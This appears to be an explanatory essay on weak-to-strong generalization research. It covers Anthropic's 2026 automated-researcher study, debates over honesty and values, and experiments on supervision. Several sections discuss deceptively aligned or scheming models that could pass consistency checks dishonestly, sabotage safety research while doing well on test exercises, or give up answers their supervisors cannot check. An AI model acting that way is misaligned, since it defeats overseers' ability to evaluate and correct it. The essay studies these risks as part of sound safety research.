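Wen and colleagues took two of the methods the agents had developed on chat preferences and applied them to judging solutions to math and coding problems. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate but not the methods themselves. According to Anthropic, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for code. The other method reached 0.75 on math but made results worse on code, apparently because it relied on the student's initial predictions, which were much less accurate on code.

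The math result is good evidence that 0.97 was not just an accident of repeated testing. But the second method also did excellently on chat and well on math before it failed on code. Someone with correct answers only for chat and math would have had no reason to expect that failure.

The researchers also tried the label-error method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It raised the score on a chat helpfulness dataset by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The main problem was that the base model, when forced to choose between two responses, gave each a probability close to 50%. With probabilities that close, the method has little basis for changing the supervisor's labels, so the student learns mostly from the original ones.

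Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit Sonnet's opinion, since they asked it only for a single letter. Letting it reason first might have worked better. Anthropic's announcement calls the method tested in production the agents' most effective, but the technical report gives its PGR as 0.78. The method that reached 0.97 has apparently not been tested in production.

### How each side can read the study

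Optimists can point out that the main task was preference prediction, which had the worst results in 2023. If a PGR of 0.97 is possible with different models on a similar task, the low 2023 figures may be due more to the methods than to weak supervision. For this task, the study also casts doubt on EleutherAI's suggestion that naive training already brings out nearly all of the student's knowledge.

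The result also fits the original hope of making measurable progress through experiments. The researchers could still understand the agents' methods, and checking those methods took far less time than inventing them would have.

Pessimists can reply that the agents made this progress by submitting their work to a server that had the right answers, which nobody will have for the tasks that superalignment is about. Moving a method from tasks with known answers to new ones failed with the second method on code and brought no clear gain on Sonnet 4.

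The student was also only eight times the size of its supervisor, and the agents were far more capable than either. In the real problem, developers would have to rely on AI agents to do the research, and those agents' own alignment might be in question. The agents also tended to converge on the same ideas, which suggests that nine copies of one model are less independent than nine people would be. The copies may well overlook the same flaws in each other's work.

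The optimists seem to have the stronger case that more performance could be recovered than the 2023 methods recovered. The study does much less to address the pessimists' main worry, which is how anyone would choose a method without correct answers to check it against.

An August 2026 follow-up tested its methods better than the April study did, although on a different problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents train models to avoid ten kinds of bad behavior, including flattery and revealing private information. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one benchmark for each behavior completely hidden. On all ten, the agents' top method beat the untrained model, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

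The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The best agent method did better than the best human one on all seven behaviors the ideas covered. This comparison again somewhat favors the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts. Agents that started from a human idea did no better or worse than those that didn't.

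When agents worked towards only one benchmark, their methods did not generalize. This supports the April study's recommendation that agents develop weak-to-strong methods on several datasets at once. But the follow-up did not use weak supervision, and Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to judge.

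## Does recovering accuracy tell us anything about values or honesty?

PGR is based on accuracy, so even the 0.97 that Anthropic's agents reached in 2026 shows only that a student could predict which responses people prefer. It doesn't show that the student would write such responses, or answer honestly when nobody could check. Some people therefore object that weak-to-strong experiments study capability, not alignment. A 2025 workshop paper, *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, makes the milder criticism that existing experiments differ in important ways from the actual goal of alignment.

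The plan behind the 2023 paper partly answers the objection, because it needs a model that judges well before it needs one that behaves well. A safety classifier doesn't need good values, but it must report its best judgment, including on programs that people can't check.

Burns and colleagues call a model honest if it reports what it believes, and truthful if what it reports is true. PGR measures only truthfulness. A model that believes a popular myth and repeats it is honest but wrong. A model that represents the myth as false but repeats it because raters like to hear it is dishonest. PGR counts both answers as the same error.

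The strong ceiling, which is the same model trained on correct labels, gives researchers some way to distinguish a student that doesn't know an answer from one that knows it but doesn't give it. If the ceiling model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and the student gets 800, the student missed at least 100 questions that the ceiling model answered correctly. The student may have known those answers, which is why "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" presents its setup as a way to study honesty. But the ceiling model may have learned some of those answers from its correct labels, in which case the student wasn't withholding them.

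### Should a student improve on its teacher's preferences?

With preferences, it is less clear that a student should outperform its supervisor at all. An early commenter on the paper pointed out that the reward-modeling result could support the opposite reading. If a superintelligent model trained on people's preferences simply adopts them, that might be great news for alignment. Yet PGR gives a higher score to a model that treats those preferences as a flawed approximation of some other, "correct" set and adopts that set instead.

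Burns and colleagues measured agreement between students and supervisors directly and found it high on every task, including reward modeling, so the students probably copied many of their supervisors' preferences. A PGR of 10% doesn't show this by itself. If a supervisor picks the right response 64% of the time and its student 65%, they could agree on anywhere from 29% to 99% of the pairs.

The commenter accepted that people would want more than imitation in one situation, the one with the million lines of code. People may know what outcome they want, such as a job well done and nobody hurt, without knowing which of two incomprehensible actions leads to it. Raters would then choose more or less at random. The commenter didn't expect anyone to train a model this way, because developers would realize that the raters were guessing and try something else.

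The commenter suggested that developers try telling the model what they want. They could train it to follow many kinds of instructions on tasks that people can judge, then instruct it to do a good job without hurting anyone. The model would probably learn the obvious rule of doing whatever the instruction asks, rather than a bizarre rule with an exception for tasks beyond human ability. This would not work on a deceptively aligned model, but the commenter thought all the other techniques would be equally useless against one.

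The 2023 prompting results fit this suggestion, since the largest models did well on many tasks with only a short instruction. But developers who relied on it would still be assuming that a rule learned on tasks they can check carries over to tasks they can't, which is what weak-to-strong research is meant to test. Raters can also skip a question when they know they are guessing, but they don't always know. The more harmful labels come from raters who are confident and wrong, and developers wouldn't know to stop collecting those.

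### Intent and mistakes

Burns and colleagues answer that a student should learn what its supervisor is trying to convey without copying the mistakes. In their announcement, they said the critical question is whether the strong model will generalize according to the supervisor's "underlying intent".

For science questions, intent and mistakes are easy to separate because the supervisor is supposed to mark correct answers as correct, and which answers are correct is a matter of fact. For preferences, the researchers had to take the intent from human raters, so they counted any disagreement between the small supervisor and the raters as a mistake by the supervisor.

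But a supervisor can disagree with the raters for different reasons. Suppose one response to a programming question is curt but works, and another is friendly but contains a bug. The raters preferred the curt one and the supervisor chose the friendly one. The supervisor may have missed the bug, or it may have given friendliness more weight than the raters did. If the student chooses the curt response, PGR goes up in both cases. The difference would matter a great deal if the supervisors were people. They would be glad to have a model catch a bug they had missed, but the commenter was worried about a model that overrules them because they care about friendliness.

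The reward-modeling result therefore doesn't settle the dispute. The students may have kept their supervisors' priorities, failed to correct the supervisors' oversights, or both. A better test would give the supervisor a harmless preference, such as for short answers, and see whether the student keeps it while correcting the supervisor's factual errors. The small persona experiment by Somerstep and colleagues came close to this test.

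Another reader of the paper suggested that the student should predict separately what the supervisor will say and what is right. It might predict, for example, that flattery raises the supervisor's score without improving the answer. When two explanations fit the labels equally well, the student would write test cases that distinguish them and are simple enough for the supervisor to label accurately, then learn from the supervisor's labels. This would make good use of a strong model's skill at predicting people. But it also requires the student to work out which tricks fool its supervisor, so it is safe only if the student has no reason to use them.

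### A technique or a model of the problem?

Some of the confusion arises because "weak-to-strong generalization" is used for both a model of the alignment problem and a technique for solving it. Burns and colleagues introduced it as an analogy for people supervising superhuman models, which would make it a model of the problem that researchers can use to develop methods. But Leike and others describe it as an approach that developers could combine with scalable oversight, and the appendix to the Burns paper lists it among the techniques for aligning an automated researcher, without specifying a procedure. In 2025 a forum user asked whether it is an alignment technique at all, and suspected that in some of these proposals the phrase means little more than the hope that a powerful model will generalize well from imperfect labels.

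Someone who replied to the question used "weak-to-strong generalization" to mean both a research area and the phenomenon in which a student learns what a weaker teacher is trying to demonstrate. A technique would have to specify how people give the demonstrations and how the student uses them.

The boundary between weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight is also blurry. The label-error method from Anthropic's 2026 study uses the strong model to rewrite the weak labels, then trains the student on the rewritten labels. We could describe that as better generalization or as better supervision.

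The confidence loss is a technique, and its PGR shows how well it worked on the paper's language tasks. That result supports conclusions about people supervising superhuman models only if the experiment resembles that situation. The resemblance is poor for values, because the supervisors had no values of their own for a student to respect or override, and for honesty, because the students had no reason to lie.

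### Questions without an answer key

Burns and colleagues assume that people can align a superhuman researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe without first resolving hard philosophical questions about human values. One commenter objected that the researcher will probably have to resolve those questions itself. Getting it to do this well looks like a very difficult case of weak-to-strong generalization, and the commenter wasn't sure how anyone could tell whether it had done so.

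This is worse than the usual lack of labels because researchers couldn't calculate a PGR for these questions. Philosophers disagree about whether a large population with modest lives is better than a small one with excellent lives, and there is no agreed group of experts whose answers researchers could hold back for grading. Averaging many people's labels wouldn't help much, because the disagreement isn't random error.

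Another commenter replied that the automated researcher may not need philosophy if people use it only for uncontroversial purposes, such as extending life and making money. But OpenAI wanted it to align vastly smarter systems, and someone would have to decide what those systems should aim for.

Philosophical ability may also come with general intelligence. In a separate forum discussion, one participant thought AI systems approaching strong superintelligence were likely to be philosophically competent in some sense. Another put the chance at perhaps 30 to 40%, assuming the system does what its developers intend and they make no special effort to teach it philosophy. "Competent" here meant only that the system wouldn't cause an existential catastrophe through bad philosophy. If the more optimistic participant is right, supervisors would only need to elicit this ability, but they might still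 be unable to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

### Students with no reason to mislead

A model is deceptively aligned when it behaves well in training because it is pursuing other goals and knows that it is in training. The 2023 plan assumes that base models won't do this, because they won't have long-term goals.

The plan's assumption that the model has no long-term goals fits awkwardly with the paper's suggestion that superhuman models may gain much of their knowledge through reinforcement learning. A model that has learned to achieve difficult objectives that way is much less like a base model and seems more likely to have long-term goals. The abilities that people want to elicit might come with those goals.

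The students in the 2023 experiments had no known motive to mislead anyone, so their results are not evidence about a model that has one. High accuracy also doesn't show that a model is honest. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and that a deceptive model would answer every checkable question as well as an honest one. The chance that the model is deceptive remains 10%, however high its PGR is.

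Tests help if deceptive models sometimes fail them. If each of ten independent checks has a 20% chance of catching such a model, it will pass all ten about 11% of the time. Assuming honest models always pass, a model that passes all ten has about a 1% chance of being deceptive. This is roughly why Leike wanted many different consistency checks.

Mowshowitz replied that adding checks also selects for systems that find ways to pass them, including dishonest ways. People who face constant tests for inconsistency may at first learn something close to honesty, but if the tests continue, they learn to lie in a very particular way. If developers train against the checks, passing ten of them is no longer ten independent pieces of evidence. A similar problem affects Leike's later optimism, which rested partly on models misbehaving less in automated tests during 2025. Those results are reassuring only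 if the models behave the same way outside the tests.

### Testing with and without scheming

*Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a December 2023 post by Ansh Radhakrishnan, written with help from researchers at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposed evaluating methods both when the strong model is "scheming" and when it isn't. A scheming model is one that is trying to defeat people's attempts to evaluate and control it.

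If researchers assume the model isn't scheming, they can choose a subject with known answers, hide the answers, and try everything else to make the model perform as well as possible. The 2023 experiment was a test of this kind.

If researchers assume that the strong model is scheming, one team submits a method and an opposing team trains copies of the model to undermine that method. The first team must then show that its method still works on those copies. The test is meant to be harder than real conditions, so a method that passes should also work on a model that schemes without being trained to.

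Weak-to-strong methods are at a disadvantage in this second test because they leave the hardest judgments to the student, and the opposing team controls the student. One commenter on the post expected that no weak-to-strong method could ever do well on it but that some forms of scalable oversight would.

Radhakrishnan thought the test was probably too harsh on many weak-to-strong methods. Some analyze a student's internal activity, so the opposing team must be allowed to reshape that activity, which a real scheming model probably couldn't do to the same extent. The test also assumes that researchers won't learn much about how training shapes a model's generalization, even though that is the goal of weak-to-strong research. But a more lenient test might miss real scheming. Radhakrishnan concluded that it was unclear how to gain significant confidence that weak-to-strong methods would work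 on scheming models, though this didn't seem fatal.

### Hard subjects that people can check

Radhakrishnan also proposed relying less on generalization from easy questions to hard ones. Some subjects where people can check a model's work may be as hard as AI safety. Designing secure cryptographic protocols might be one, if people are better at it than at AI safety mainly because they have spent more time on it. Developers could supervise a model well in such subjects and hope that its good work carries over to safety research. They could also use these subjects to test the models they plan to deploy, instead of testing weaker ones and extrapolating.

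In a comment on *AI #43*, another researcher developed the idea of testing methods this way. For example, string theory could stand in for theoretical alignment research. Researchers would try to get important results from a model without help from string theorists, then ask the theorists to grade the work. By repeating this across several subjects, they could check whether a method chosen on some also works on the others. The commenter was reasonably optimistic about finding similar enough subjects for moderately superhuman models, but not for far more capable ones.

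The commenter worried more about training a model on these subjects than about testing it on them. Even a model that isn't scheming might learn to predict what people would conclude from the evidence they have. Such a model would appear to generalize well where the evidence is sound, but would fail where it isn't.

Anthropic's 2026 study suggests that testing may be harder than the commenter hoped. One method worked on chat and math but failed on code, even though nobody had reason to suspect scheming. The three tasks may be too different, but then developers would need a way to know in advance which subjects are similar enough to safety research.

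The proposal is also less useful for questions about values. Radhakrishnan expected that moving from cryptography to safety research would be like moving to another field of computer science. Moving from cryptography to population ethics, which covers questions like the one about large and small populations, would probably be harder than moving from easy questions to hard ones.

Radhakrishnan and the commenter both acknowledged that scheming models could defeat the proposal entirely. Such a model could probably tell a cryptography exercise from real safety research, so it could do good work on the exercise and sabotage the research. For these models, the commenter put more hope in AI control, which tries to prevent a model from doing serious harm even if it is working against its developers.

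### What happens when a second goal competes with the supervisor's

In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for something like deception in a weak-to-strong experiment. They gave strong students a second goal that conflicted with the supervisor's and checked which answers got worse.

The supervisor's goal was harmlessness, and the task was to choose the less harmful of two responses. In the first set of experiments, the models ranged from the smallest GPT-2 to a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model. Yang and colleagues trained the supervisors on 4,000 pairs with correct labels and had them label another 4,000 for the students. Some students learned only from these weak labels. Others also trained on 4,000 examples of helpful responses, since helpfulness can conflict with harmlessness. For a third group, an extra term in the loss rewarded students whenever they leaned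 towards the harmful response during training.

Yang and colleagues counted a model as knowing an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right response a probability of at least 75%. They then found the test questions that a student got right without the second goal but wrong with it, and calculated:

deception score = (lost answers that the strong model knows and the weak model doesn't) / (all lost answers)

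If the second goal makes a student lose 100 correct answers, and 30 of them are answers that only the strong model knows, the score is 0.3. Yang and colleagues argue that the student should lose these answers last, because the strong model is sure of them and the supervisor can't notice the loss.

The scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5, especially with the smallest GPT-2 as the supervisor. They rose with stronger students and fell with stronger supervisors. The main findings stayed the same when students were trained on the supervisor's choices of response without its confidence in them, and in further tests with models as large as Llama 3 70B.

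Losing answers at random would be enough to produce a score above zero. If only the strong model knows the answers to 30% of the test questions, the score would be about 0.3. Yang and colleagues examined this with the largest GPT-2 as the supervisor. As students got stronger, the score rose faster than the share of such questions, so the larger share can't fully explain the rise. They concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceiving weak ones.

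For the students that got the direct push, the formula for the loss suggests a simpler explanation. While a student leans towards the harmful response, its loss on that pair is lowest when the probability it gives the harmless response is:

w / (1 + α)

Here w is the probability that the supervisor gives the harmless response, and α is the strength of the push, which was 0.5 in the main experiments. If the supervisor is 90% sure, the result is 0.9/1.5, or 60%, so training brings the student back to the harmless response. If the supervisor is only 60% sure, the result is 40%, and the student stays with the harmful one. The outcome changes at w = 75%, which is also the level at which Yang and colleagues count the supervisor as knowing the answer.

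So during training, the push does lasting damage only on questions whose answers the supervisor doesn't know. The student would probably carry this pattern over to similar test questions without having to work out what its supervisor knows.

This doesn't explain the results when the second goal was helpfulness. In that case, Yang and colleagues also tried training students on only the weak labels that were both correct and confident, and the scores did not improve. They suspect that strong models have some other way of inferring which questions their supervisors can answer. But the filtered labels also give a student less guidance on the kinds of questions that are hard for its supervisor, so the second goal may have more influence on those questions.

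Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern without a second goal when they compared weakly supervised students with models trained on correct labels. They acknowledge that in this case they can't fully separate deception from the ordinary effect of wrong labels.

Adding an intermediate model helped somewhat. With the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral as the final student, it raised accuracy and consistently lowered the deception score, probably because the intermediate model could correctly answer some questions that the original supervisor couldn't.

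"Deception" seems too strong a word for what these experiments measured, because they don't show that any student was trying to mislead its supervisor. The results are still a problem for weak supervision, since developers usually train a model for several goals at once. At a score of 0.5, half the answers lost to a competing goal are outside the supervisor's knowledge, so a supervisor checking the student's work could easily miss them.
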